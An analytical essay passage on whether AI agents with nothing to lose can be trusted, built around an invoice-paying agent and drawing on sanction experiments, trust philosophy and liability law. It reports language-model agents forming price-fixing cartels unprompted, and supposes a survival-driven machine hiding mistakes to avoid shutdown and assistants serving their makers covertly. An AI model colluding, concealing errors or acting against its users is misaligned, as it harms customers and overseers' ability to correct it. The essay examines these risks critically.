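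Under the heading "Nothing to Lose", the author argues that an AI system has no pain and no fear of death, so nothing inside it resists when its trained behaviour breaks down. In people, pain starts the process of correcting bad judgement. The author admits that pain doesn't make anyone's judgement correct, since people are cruel "even while it hurts".

*Can Machines That Have No Sense of Risk Be Trusted?* considers the objection that people trust bridges, which feel no pain. It agrees that the absence of pain is not itself the problem. A bridge makes no decisions, and engineers can calculate the load it will bear. The essay argues that the problem begins where written rules run out. In a company, a person then has to decide, and unease guides him before he can give reasons for it. An AI system has only the written rules. If the owner's instructions are to pay every matched invoice on its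 due date, the agent pays even when a bookkeeper would reread the merchant's email because something about it seemed off.

But the owner needs something to notice the odd email and hold the payment, and unease is only one way to do that. The author replies that unease never gets into the training data, because people write down only a fraction of what moves them. Yet a list of the payments an uneasy bookkeeper held back, showing which were fraudulent, records the results of his unease even if he never explained it. Software can learn from such a list. How much it would learn is an empirical question, which can't be settled by claiming that feelings are hard to describe.

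The author's main evidence that sanctions keep people cooperating is an experiment published in 2002 by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary, describes the design. Players in groups of four each received 20 money units and could put any amount into a common pool, which the experimenters enlarged and divided equally. A player earned the most by putting in nothing and taking a share of what the others gave, even though the group as a whole earned the most when everyone put in everything. In one condition, players could also punish low contributors, giving up one unit for every three that the punished player lost.

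Sigmund (2007) describes groups playing six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions fell in the first six rounds, then rose quickly to almost 100 per cent once players could punish. This happened even when the experimenters formed new groups after every round so that nobody met the same player twice. In those groups, punishers paid to improve the behaviour of people whose later contributions would benefit only others. Fehr and Gächter concluded that negative emotions towards free riders drove the punishing.

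The experiment is good evidence that the prospect of loss can stop people from free-riding. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because contributing took no skill. The players knew what the cooperative choice was and preferred to keep their money. Fines worked because the players wanted money, which was also why they were tempted to free-ride. A fine could deter a bookkeeper from stealing for much the same reason, but a bookkeeper who falls for a clever forgery is making a mistake that doesn't come from wanting money.

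Sanctions also enforce whatever the people imposing them favour. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found more antisocial punishment, in which players punish those who contribute, in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. They concluded that the chance to punish benefits a society only if strong norms of cooperation accompany it. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that punishment helped to enforce a norm of contributing even in a game where contributing was inefficient for the group. The essay's author accepts that the content of norms varies, and counts echo chambers as the same mechanism in a smaller group. If everyone in an office pads their expenses, fear of what colleagues will think keeps the new bookkeeper quiet.

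Much honest behaviour may not depend on the threat of penalties. In *Trust and Cooperation*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2022) reports that legal scholars widely hold that people behave in a trustworthy way mainly because they voluntarily follow social norms, and less because of legal threats. This view fits the essay's emphasis on guilt and shame better than it fits Illingworth's mortgage example.

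### Failures that a stake would not prevent

A stake makes people try harder, so it helps only where they fail because they aren't trying hard enough. Suppose a bookkeeper whom nobody would ever blame lets a serious fraud through in 3 months out of 100. In two of those months he didn't bother to ring the timber merchant. In the third he did ring, but the fraudster had taken over the merchant's phone line. Fear for his job might have prevented the first two failures, but no threat, however severe, would have prevented the third.

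Suppose the invoice agent phones about every new account number because its instructions require it. It avoids the two failures that fear would have prevented, and having something to lose would not help it avoid the third. Experiments can test the separate question of whether real AI systems change their behaviour when someone attaches a penalty to failure.

One of Illingworth's examples fits this pattern better than it fits his own diagnosis. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon each set the price of a biology textbook based on the other's price. One charged 1.27 times its rival's price and the other 0.998 times, so each full round raised the price by about 27%, and it eventually reached $23,698,655.93. Illingworth says the programs failed to recognise that the price was absurd because they had nothing to lose. But a maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb, and the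 booksellers, who did have something to lose, had not thought to set one.

Having a lot to lose also causes failures. A bookkeeper who realises on Monday that he sent £20,000 to the wrong account on Friday has a strong reason to say nothing, because he may lose his job if he speaks up. Meanwhile, the bank's chance of recovering the money shrinks by the hour. An agent with no job to protect has no such reason to keep quiet.

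### No reason to cheat, and no reason not to

The agent does not want a car, a holiday or a pay rise, so it has no use for the £20,000. Someone could argue that an agent without self-interest might therefore make fairer decisions than a person.

*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* argues that having no stake does not make an agent reliably fair. The essay defines justice as a group's capacity to detect and correct bad behaviour, and holds that it developed among creatures whose need for one another kept their selfishness in check. Removing the selfishness also removes the conditions in which that capacity formed. One unbiased decision does not guarantee that the next will be unbiased, and an agent with no stake will produce fair and unfair decisions "with equal ease", depending on how its makers trained it.

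The author is right that a system can lack a motive to cheat without having a motive to be honest. A system with no self-interest may also still cheat if cheating serves its goal. Illingworth cites researchers at Wharton who put learning agents into simulated financial markets, where the agents settled into fixing prices without being told to collude. When the researchers gave agents based on language models a chat channel, those agents formed explicit cartels within eight rounds. None of them stood to spend the profits. Similarly, if the owner of the joinery firm judged her agent only by how few invoices were overdue, it might learn to pay doubtful ones.

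The essay's answer is less convincing as a reason to think that fair decisions will not last. A calculator has no stake in arithmetic and nothing in it resists a wrong answer, but it keeps giving right ones. Whether an AI system's good behaviour will carry over to new situations depends on what its training produced, and people can investigate that without giving the system something to fear. The author accepts that outside correction keeps present systems in order, and worries mainly about what will happen once AI systems take over their own design and people lose control of that correction.

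### Punishing something that cannot mind

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. The designers did not choose the act and may have been unable to foresee it. The commanding officer ordered the weapon's use, but the more autonomous it is, the less control he had over what it did and the less fair it is to blame him. That leaves the machine, and Sparrow argues that nobody can punish a machine unless it can suffer. The army could scrap the weapon, but that would mean nothing to it. Other writers call this a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the choice.

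Engineers could not simply solve this problem by building robots that suffer. Such robots would deserve as much protection as the soldiers they replaced, so sending them to fight instead would lose its moral point.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues, against Sparrow, that there are reasons to punish robots. Some purposes of punishment do not require suffering. If the invoice agent misdirects a payment, the developer can withdraw and retrain it, which may correct every copy at once, whereas dismissing one bookkeeper at best frightens the others. But retraining cannot provide the satisfaction of seeing the wrongdoer suffer for what he did. Victims of a war crime may strongly want that, but the owner of the joinery firm would probably be satisfied with getting her £20,000 back.

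Sparrow's argument also gives no reason to expect that a machine will commit more atrocities than soldiers do. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think the machine is safer, even though nobody could justly punish it for the atrocities it did commit.

### A body to protect

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose building machines to which something would matter. Engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask "whose goals?" They think an intelligent agent should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps temperature, water and other bodily conditions within the range where life is possible.

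According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio reason that feelings are signals that something in the body needs attention. A robot whose owners keep its wires connected and its temperature comfortable does not need such signals. A machine that could monitor its own condition and come to harm might develop something like them, and would then act to reduce threats to its existence. Man and Damasio hope soft robotics will help make this possible. For Damasio, though, being breakable is not enough. When an interviewer in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* asked about computers with bodies, he agreed that anyone could destroy one with an axe, but said that human bodies are vulnerable in a different way because they grow, age and die.

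A machine of this kind would have a stake in its own survival, but it might still be indifferent to the timber merchant. If it expected the owner to switch it off after a serious mistake, it would have the same reason as the frightened bookkeeper to hide it. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* similarly argues that a machine's wish to survive would support trust only if its survival also depended on its relations with people, and that a survival drive without that dependence "makes things worse". The paper offers no way to guarantee that dependence, and says that even both together would guarantee nothing. Other proposals would give AI systems something more like wages.

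### Whether AI systems have nothing to lose

All these arguments assume that present AI systems have no interests, meaning that nothing can go well or badly for them. Some of the companies that build these systems are less sure of this than most people are. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether what happens to them matters for their own sake. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

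Asking chatbots whether they have anything at stake will not settle the question, because a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing would probably talk about fear and hope whether or not it had either. Mitchell notes that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, but she thinks they have none, because there is no self "for which anything is at stake". She adds that this is her view, and it is hard to see what would prove it.

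Even if an AI system did have interests, it might have no stake in paying the right people. The invoice agent might be able to suffer, yet not suffer when a payment goes to the wrong person. If the owner cancels her subscription after the fraud, it is unclear whether the agent has lost anything, or even what "the agent" refers to, since the same model may go on working for thousands of other firms.

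If an agent had interests, Haugeland and Smith would still ask whether it cared about getting the payments right, just as one might ask about a bookkeeper whose only interests lie outside his work. The argument from sanctions would change more, because penalties could then work on the agent as they do on people. But the agent would also have a motive to steal or conceal things, and the owner would have to watch for both.

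If an agent did have something to lose, Sparrow's argument would change the most. There would be someone to punish, and punishing the wrong system, or the right one too harshly, would be unjust. People would also have to ask whether they may copy such a system, delete it or make it work without pay. Much of the appeal of the invoice agent is that its owner can cancel it at any time and owe it nothing.

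## The view that trust does not need a trustee who can lose

Some philosophers define trust by a change in the truster, who stops checking, worrying or supervising. They think it is a mistake to define it by traits of the trustee, such as good will, responsibility, a conscience or a fear of dismissal. On their definitions, the owner of the joinery firm can trust the invoice agent whether or not the agent has anything to lose.

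### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that to trust something to do its job is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will. A novice climber and an experienced one may both rely completely on the same rope, but the novice keeps wondering whether it will hold, while the experienced climber thinks only about the climb. On Nguyen's account, the experienced climber trusts the rope and the novice does not yet.

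Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept straight away that the thing will perform, and to brush aside doubts about accepting it. An owner who trusted her agent in this way would not check the evidence for each payment, because the question of whether it was fine would not come up. She would reconsider if she had a strong enough reason, such as a call from the timber merchant asking where his money is, but not for every small oddity. Nguyen compares this to Holton's account of willpower, in which someone who makes a resolution also intends not to reconsider it when temptation comes. People have limited attention, so they need to treat some things as settled to think about others.

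People can ask general questions about a thing and still trust it. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how fallible human memory is but never doubts her own memory of what she had for breakfast. The owner could likewise read alarming articles about payment fraud every week and keep accepting whatever the agent does.

Nguyen's best evidence that this attitude differs from reliance is that people can lose it and still rely on the same things. Another driver once swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Afterwards Nguyen depended on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their good will, but could no longer drive without suspicion. Earthquake survivors still have to stand on the ground, but Nguyen quotes one who wrote of being "betrayed by the ground underneath you".

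Nguyen agrees with Baier that the possibility of betrayal is a mark of trust, but explains it differently. Nguyen argues that people build the things they trust into their own thinking and acting. When one of those things fails, they feel much as they do when their hands shake or their memory fails, although nobody thinks that a hand has wronged them. Nguyen treats this unquestioning attitude as another form of trust and does not want to replace the accounts based on good will or commitment. The owner might have both forms of trust in a bookkeeper but only the unquestioning form in the agent.

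### Trust as a saving on supervision

Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, reaches a similar idea by studying programs that deal with each other. Suppose one program buys goods from another. If the buyer trusts the seller, it doesn't have to spend time checking the seller's reliability before it buys, or supervise the seller. Taddeo therefore treats trust as a property of the purchase (that it takes the buyer less effort) rather than as a separate relation between buyer and seller. *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (Taddeo, 2017) applies the same idea to people and to groups that mix people with machines.

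Taddeo argues that if trust linked the two parties directly, anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust him to be a good lawyer or astronaut. This argument is weak, though the definition does not depend on it. Most philosophers already say that one party trusts another *to do something*, so trusting someone as a seller does not imply trusting him as a lawyer or astronaut.

Taddeo's programs trust a candidate only on the basis of its record. They divide its successes by its attempts at similar tasks and compare the result with a threshold, which must be high enough that delegating is no riskier than doing the task themselves. The record can come from the candidate's dealings with others, as it does on websites that collect ratings.

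Taddeo also gives a formula for the level of trust. If x is the share of its resources that the truster uses, from 0 to 1, the level of trust y is

y = (1 − 2x)³

which runs from 1, complete trust, down to −1, complete distrust. Suppose the owner would need 20 hours a month to pay all the bills herself, and count those 20 hours as x = 1. If she spends 2 hours checking the agent's payments, x is 0.1 and her trust is 0.8³, or about 0.51. At 5 hours it is about 0.13 and at 10 hours it is zero. Beyond that she distrusts the agent.

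These numbers are less exact than they look. Taddeo uses the cube to allow for the influence of context, and accepts other odd powers. Friendlier settings get higher powers, because the same amount of checking should indicate less trust there. With a fifth power, 2 hours of checking gives a lower figure, 0.33 instead of 0.51. But 15 hours gives −0.03 instead of −0.13, so heavy checking in a friendly setting would indicate *less* distrust, which seems backwards. The formula illustrates the claim that trust falls as supervision rises, but the owner could not use it to measure her trust in the agent.

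In *Developing artificial agents worthy of trust*, written for people who build such agents, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) define trust broadly, as a relation that can hold between people, between programs, or between a person and a program. The truster decides to delegate something that matters to them, expecting to gain by it and accepting a risk. The less the truster knows about the trustee, the greater the risk and the more trust the decision takes. The trustee need not know it is trusted, so Buechner's argument that machines can never know this would not count against trusting them.

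Grodzinsky and colleagues' main example is a small file that website owners use to ask automated web crawlers to stay out of certain pages. Nothing forces a crawler to obey, but a 2007 study found the file on more than 38 per cent of the websites it examined, and they take this as evidence that people trusted crawlers on a huge scale. It is also evidence that people trusted those who ran the crawlers, because some website owners tried to shame the operators, rather than the crawlers, when the file was ignored.

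### Ferrario's degrees of trust

In 2020, Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò proposed an account of trust in AI that Zanotti and colleagues describe as having two steps. At first, a doctor, for example, relies on a diagnostic system but keeps revising her beliefs about how well it performs. She begins to trust it when she relies on it without gathering more information about it. If she also believes she is justified in doing so, her trust is reflective.

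On that account trust is either present or absent, but *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) treats it as a matter of degree. In this view, anyone who relies on something trusts it to some extent, and trusts it less the more time, effort and other resources they put into monitoring it, which means overseeing it and being ready to step in.

Ferrario reaches this view by asking what people want when they rely on AI, rather than what must be added to reliance to make it trust. They want their reliance to be appropriate, which means following the system when it is right and their own judgment when it is wrong. They also want it to be efficient, so that it does not waste their time, and calibrated, which means relying on the system because of what it can actually do.

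The first two do not always go together, as in the case of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob also studies the system's documentation closely, interrupts other doctors on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and has an engineer build him a special interface. He gets the same results as his colleagues with much more time and effort, so on Ferrario's account he trusts the system less than they do.

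The invoice example shows how trust and efficiency are connected. Handing the invoices to the agent is worth £500 a month to the owner, and a fraud would cost her £20,000. Suppose the agent would fall for a fraud in 1 month out of 100, every such fraud involves new bank details, and the owner values her time at £25 an hour. If she never checks, she is about £300 a month ahead on average. If she spends three minutes on each of the two hundred invoices and catches every fraud, her ten hours cost £250 and leave her £250 ahead, which is worse than not checking at all. But if she checks only the six or so invoices a month that give new bank details, and spends ten minutes ringing each supplier, she catches the same frauds for £25 and is £475 ahead.

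In Ferrario's terms, she trusts the agent most when she checks nothing and least when she checks everything. The best arrangement is for her to check only a little. Checking nothing would save the most effort, but she would then rely on the agent inappropriately in the one month when it is wrong. Her reason for checking so little also matters. If she does it because she is busy, and the agent happens to be good, her reliance has worked out by luck and is not calibrated.

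Ferrario adds, based on a mathematical model that Loi and colleagues published in 2023, that trust also rises with the gain the truster expects after allowing for possible losses. This explains how Bob can come to trust the system more as he grows more confident that it will be right, even if hospital rules require him to keep making the same checks. But if the bank caps payments so that the worst month costs £2,000 instead of £20,000, the owner's expected gain from never checking rises by £180 a month. Oddly, her trust in the agent would then rise too, although she thinks no better of it than before. Most people would say that the cap lets her manage with less trust. Ferrario admits that researchers have yet to test the model systematically.

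### Obligations that come with a function

If trust is only a lack of checking, it leaves out the idea that the agent *ought* to pay the right people. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) account for this idea without assuming that the agent has a mind. They hold that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come from its function. A heart that does not pump blood is failing to do what it is supposed to do, even though it has made no promise. Similarly, software whose function is to pay a firm's suppliers is supposed to pay them and not an impostor.

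Ferrario describes a related view, which Jacovi and colleagues developed from Hawley's idea that trust concerns commitments. On this view, the commitments are "contracts", the capabilities that a system is supposed to maintain wherever people use it, which its designers translate into technical requirements. Hawley's definition left open whether something with no interests can have commitments, and this view offers a possible answer. But the owner and the seller may disagree about what the agent is for. The owner wants it to stop doubtful payments, while a seller who charges per payment may have built it mainly to be quick.

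Simion and Willard-Kyle (2024) defend a more permissive view of when trust is justified. If a norm in force requires someone to do something, others are entitled to trust that person to do it unless they have evidence to the contrary. This is plausible for a pharmacist or a bus driver, who has usually had to qualify for the job. It would be rash to extend the view to any software with a stated function, because customers would then be entitled to trust a product merely because the company had said what it does.

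Zanotti and colleagues accept that present AI has neither motives nor moral obligations, but see no reason to model trust in machines so closely on trust in people. They propose two notions of trust. Both require the trustee to be reliable and to meet some ethical condition, which gives a vulnerable truster some assurance. For people this condition may be good will or a sense of duty, while for AI systems it includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

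One of their examples is software that detects skin cancer. It may match or beat doctors in tests and still do much worse on dark skin if it was trained mostly on pictures of light skin. This example does not quite prove their point, because the software is unreliable for patients with dark skin. A clearer case would be an invoice agent that always paid the right people but left the smallest hauliers until last because they complained least. The hauliers would have good reason not to trust it, even though it was perfectly accurate.

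Zanotti and colleagues think AI deserves its own notion of trust, unlike simpler machines such as lifts and thermostats, because it increasingly makes or shapes important decisions with little human guidance, often in ways that nobody can reconstruct. Donati, in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, also takes a middle position, arguing against both dismissing trust in such systems altogether and treating it as the "genuine" trust that people have in each other.

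### Whether these accounts only rename reliance

Ryan, who regards trust based on prediction as mere reliance, could say the same of trust based on not checking. On these accounts, the burglar trusts the homeowner if he no longer checks that she leaves at nine, and Kant's neighbours trusted Kant once they stopped comparing him with their clocks. Zanotti and colleagues also wonder whether a lack of monitoring is enough to separate trust from reliance. They doubt that examples can settle the question, since the two sides disagree about which examples are cases of trust.

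Nguyen has a good answer to the charge that this view merely renames reliance as trust. The two climbers rely on the rope equally, yet one climbs better because she isn't thinking about it, so the difference between them can't be one of reliance. The objection is stronger against Ferrario's account, which implies that even an owner who redoes every payment trusts the agent a little. Still, the hours she spends checking are real, and she has to decide how many to spend.

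A critic can accept all this and still insist that relying on something without checking it gives nobody grounds for resentment. Nguyen does not claim that people can hold a rope morally responsible, so the remaining disagreement is largely about which attitude to call trust.

### Trust that the machine has not earned

These accounts may also seem to approve of carelessness. Taddeo describes two people who let their banks pay their bills automatically. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen her bills paid on time. The other picked a bank indiscriminately because he did not want to think about bills. On Taddeo's account, both trust their banks.

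But a definition can count the careless customer as trusting his bank without implying that anyone should copy him. Nguyen likewise separates what trust is from people's reasons for trusting, and gives the example of a toddler who eats whatever his parent hands him. The toddler has no reasons at all, but any good account of trust should still count him as trusting.

A harder problem is that someone who stops checking also stops learning. Ferrario wants reliance to rest on an accurate view of what the system can do, but that view goes out of date. Grodzinsky and colleagues point out that software can change much faster and more abruptly than a person can, and they ask whether people who have come to trust a program should be told when it changes. The company behind the invoice agent might replace the agent's model overnight, and the owner's year of good experience would then apply only partly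 to the new version.

Occasional checks are of limited help. Suppose an update causes the agent to misdirect 2 of its 200 payments each month. If the owner checks 10 payments at random each month, she has slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a misdirected one in any month, so she would probably hear from the unpaid suppliers first.

### Alarm clocks and invoice agents

An unquestioning attitude towards an alarm clock is sensible because the clock fails rarely and in familiar ways, and its owner finds out the same morning. If an AI agent that pays invoices misdirects a payment, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. Fraudsters also look for the one invoice that the agent will wrongly accept, whereas nobody is trying to trick the alarm clock. Ten thousand correct payments are therefore weak evidence about how the agent will handle that invoice.

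Nguyen argues that trust in an object is often more than trust in the people who made it, and gives the example of machine-learning systems whose makers do not understand how they work. There is also good reason to keep some questions about such systems open. Nguyen's account allows for this, because people trust a thing only for certain purposes, as they trust a doctor about medicine and not about jazz. The owner can stop wondering whether the agent reads amounts correctly and still ring suppliers to check new bank details.

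That deals with the dangers she knows about. If someone invents a fraud that leaves the bank details unchanged, she will have no sign to look for, and she will trust the agent without question when she should be checking its work. A human bookkeeper might miss such a fraud too, but he might also mention that something about the invoice bothered him.

### The means to distrust

The narrow concept of trust implies that machines are the wrong sort of thing to distrust as well as to trust, which Viehoff argues is a serious problem for it. Someone who is wary of a system can still decide not to rely on it, but that does not help people who have little choice. Suppose a landlord accepts rent only through a particular payment agent. A tenant then relies on the agent every month, checks every transfer and resents having to. "Distrust" describes her attitude well, but "not relying" doesn't, because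 she does rely on the agent.

Viehoff thinks people need this attitude towards technology they barely understand, especially when the large companies behind it have different aims. Expressing trust or distrust may also push designers to meet a higher standard, much as parents may lend a teenager the car hoping to make him more responsible.

An obvious reply is that the owner can distrust the company instead, since only the company can respond to the pressure. Viehoff tentatively concludes that neither the broad nor the narrow concept would be clearly better if everyone used the same one and knew what they meant by it. But if distrust came to mean only keeping an eye on something, calling a machine untrustworthy would lose much of its force, so Viehoff has some sympathy with an intermediate account by the philosopher Philip Nickel. On Nickel's account, trusting a system means giving it discretion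 and expecting it to serve its purpose, but the blame for failure goes to its designer.

### What would count as a breach

Suppose the owner has stopped checking, and the agent sends £20,000 to a fraudster. On Nguyen's account, something the owner had made part of how she runs her firm has failed. She can fairly feel betrayed, as she might by her own memory, without thinking the agent wronged her. Viehoff also thinks trust requires the possibility that the truster's reasonable expectations will suddenly be reversed. Even between people, a breach of trust may deserve only annoyance, as when a student fails to turn up for an online office hour.

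Simion and Kelp's appeal to function can separate an agent that failed from one that was unlucky, which surprise alone cannot do. If the agent was supposed to ring suppliers about new account numbers and paid without ringing, it failed to perform its function. If it rang, but the fraudster had taken over the merchant's phone line, it did its job even though the firm lost the money. For Zanotti and colleagues, the agent could fall short even when every payment was correct, for example by treating the small hauliers unfairly.

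On Taddeo's and Ferrario's accounts, a failure mainly gives the owner a reason to supervise more. It lowers the agent's success rate, perhaps below her threshold, and she may go back to spending ten hours a month on checks. She can do this without supposing the agent has lost anything. But she is still £20,000 short, and the agent has no money to repay her.

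## The view that trust belongs to the people and firms behind the machine

The agent cannot repay the owner's £20,000, but the company that sells it might. Several writers think the debate should have been about that company from the start. In their view, a machine's lack of a stake does not matter if some person or firm has enough to lose from its failures to make sure they are rare.

In the blog post *AI & Global Governance: No One Should Trust AI* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson mainly argues that nobody should have to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people know how likely it is to do its task and can hold the humans behind it to account when it causes damage. She also argues that nobody can trust AI. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes another's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do.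 Only other software could be an AI system's peer, she says, and software doesn't trust anything. Her main argument doesn't depend on this definition, which is too narrow because toddlers trust their parents but are hardly their peers.

Bryson rejects the objection that machine learning makes AI systems too complex for their developers to be held accountable. She argues that people have held banks and governments accountable for centuries, although the humans who run them also learn and act on their own, and have brains far harder to inspect than any software. An auditor can check a bank by reading its accounts, without knowing how the bankers think. Bryson wants AI developers to keep similar records of their code, data and testing, and to be liable for damage unless they can prove that they took proper care. Her model is the car industry. She wrote in 2018 that after every fatal crash of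 a driverless car, the world knew within a week what the car had detected and why it had acted as it did.

An AI agent's records may not explain its decisions. A log could show that an invoice agent read the new bank details, matched the invoice to an order and paid without phoning the merchant, but not why it skipped the call. Still, knowing which check was missing and who could have required it is often enough to decide who should pay for the loss.

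Bryson agrees with part of the popular complaint about machines with nothing to lose. Legal deterrence works, she writes, because people suffer when they lose status, liberty or property, and nobody knows how to build an AI system that such losses would affect in the same way. She concludes that the law should never treat an AI system as a legal person, since that would create "the ultimate shell company". A shell company has few or no assets, so people can use one to shield their own assets from debts. If the seller could name the agent as the party responsible for the missing £20,000, the owner might win her case but collect nothing.

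In his December 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes trust in a friend's intentions from the confidence people have in strangers and organisations, which he calls social trust. Someone can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it. The friend is reliable because of their morals and reputation, while the post office is reliable mostly because of laws and security measures. Schneier points out that food from a fast-food restaurant staffed by teenagers is almost certainly safe, for reasons that have little to do with the teenagers' character. Most philosophers would call his social trust "reliance", but he also explains why relying on strangers so often turns out well.

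Schneier thinks that people will mistake AI systems for friends because the systems talk like people, and that companies will profit from the mistake. He calls the companies "precisely as immoral as the law and their reputations let them get away with". He worries that AI assistants will be "double agents" that seem to work for the user while serving the firm that made them. The seller of the invoice agent might, for instance, take a fee from a haulage company for having the agent pay that company's invoices early. The seller has plenty to lose, but only if somebody finds out, and until then its interests conflict with the customer's.

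For that reason Schneier wants governments to regulate the people and companies that control AI, rather than have the public simply trust the company instead of the machine. He wants penalties large enough to change their behaviour, and duties like those of doctors and accountants, who must act in their clients' best interests. He also wants publicly built AI models to compete with those of companies. Like Bryson, he assumes that a company behaves better when failure costs it money, and economists have worked out fairly exactly when that is true.

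### Why making someone pay prevents harm

Liability compensates the victim of a harm and gives whoever must pay a reason to prevent it. Suppose the seller of the invoice agent must refund every payment that goes to a fraudster, and expects two such payments a year, of £20,000 each. The seller then has reason to spend up to £40,000 a year on preventing them, even if no one at the company cares about the customer.

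This works only as long as the party that causes the harm can pay for it. Lawyers call someone who can't pay "judgment-proof", and Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such a person behaves. In his model, a party chooses how much care to take. Let x be the cost of that care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L the harm an accident would do. The efficient amount of care is the amount that minimises the total expected cost,

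x + p(x) × L

But a party whose assets y are smaller than L cannot lose more than y. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff, it will minimise

x + p(x) × y

instead. Shavell's example is someone with $30,000 who may have to pay $100,000, and who treats that prospect exactly like a liability of $30,000.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose an accident would do £1,000,000 of harm and has a 2 per cent chance of happening in a year, and each of a series of precautions costs £1,000 and halves the remaining chance. The first reduces the expected harm by £10,000, the second by £5,000, the third by £2,500 and the fourth by £1,250. A fifth would save only £625, so four are worth taking. But for someone with £10,000 in assets, even the first precaution saves only £100 in expected losses, so he takes none, and the accident stays 16 times as likely as it would be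 with all four.

The rule the courts apply also matters. Under strict liability, a party pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than proper care, which here means taking fewer than four precautions.

| Party's assets | Precautions under strict liability | Precautions under a negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| £250,000 | 2 | 2 |
| £500,000 | 3 | 4 |
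| £1,000,000 | 4 | 4 |

The two rules differ for the party with £500,000. Under strict liability, a fourth precaution would cost it £1,000 and save it £625, so it stops at three. Under the negligence rule, it takes all four, because they cost £4,000 and free it from liability, while taking three and bearing the remaining risk would cost £4,250 on average. Bryson's proposal, under which developers are liable unless they can prove due diligence, is a negligence rule with the burden of proof reversed, so it would share this advantage. But it would require courts to decide what proper care is for a kind of product that changes every few months, and if a careful company's agent still did harm, the victim would bear the loss.

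People who cannot pay for the harm they cause may also take up risky activities they should avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear power plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose no more than it owns.

Software has no assets, so it looks like the extreme case of Shavell's injurer. But his injurer skimps on care because taking care is a burden to him, whereas the invoice agent loses nothing by ringing timber merchants all day. How careful the agent is depends on the people who trained it, configured it and gave it access to the bank account. Those people do have a reason to skimp, because phone calls cost money and slow down payments. Shavell's model is therefore a reason to put the liability on someone who can both change how careful the agent is and afford to pay.

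For the missing £20,000, that might be the seller or the owner. The seller can improve the agent for every customer. The owner knows her suppliers and can ask her bank to cap what leaves the account. If the seller had to refund every loss in full, the owner would have less reason to ask for a cap, so there is a case for having her bear some of the loss.

### Whom the law makes pay

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the date of the ticket. But according to the page it linked to, the airline did not consider such requests after the journey. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

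In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another, and on that reasoning a company cannot easily blame people for relying on software it invited them to rely on.

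In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to colleagues written that week, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the tribunal's ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The case was also easy, because only one company was involved and anyone could see that the chatbot was wrong by comparing its answer with the airline's own policy. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the decision does not settle what happens when a company has been careful and its software still misleads someone.

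California has barred the airline's kind of argument by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in court that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It blocks what Bryson feared, the use of AI as a shell company, but defendants keep all their other defences. The law also doesn't decide which of the people or firms involved is liable, so a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did, or that the customer set it up badly, and the customer can blame the developer.

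The European Union has a broader rule in its new product liability directive, 2024/2853. The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market after that date. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024) said the aim was to ensure that "there is always a business within the EU that can be held liable". A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

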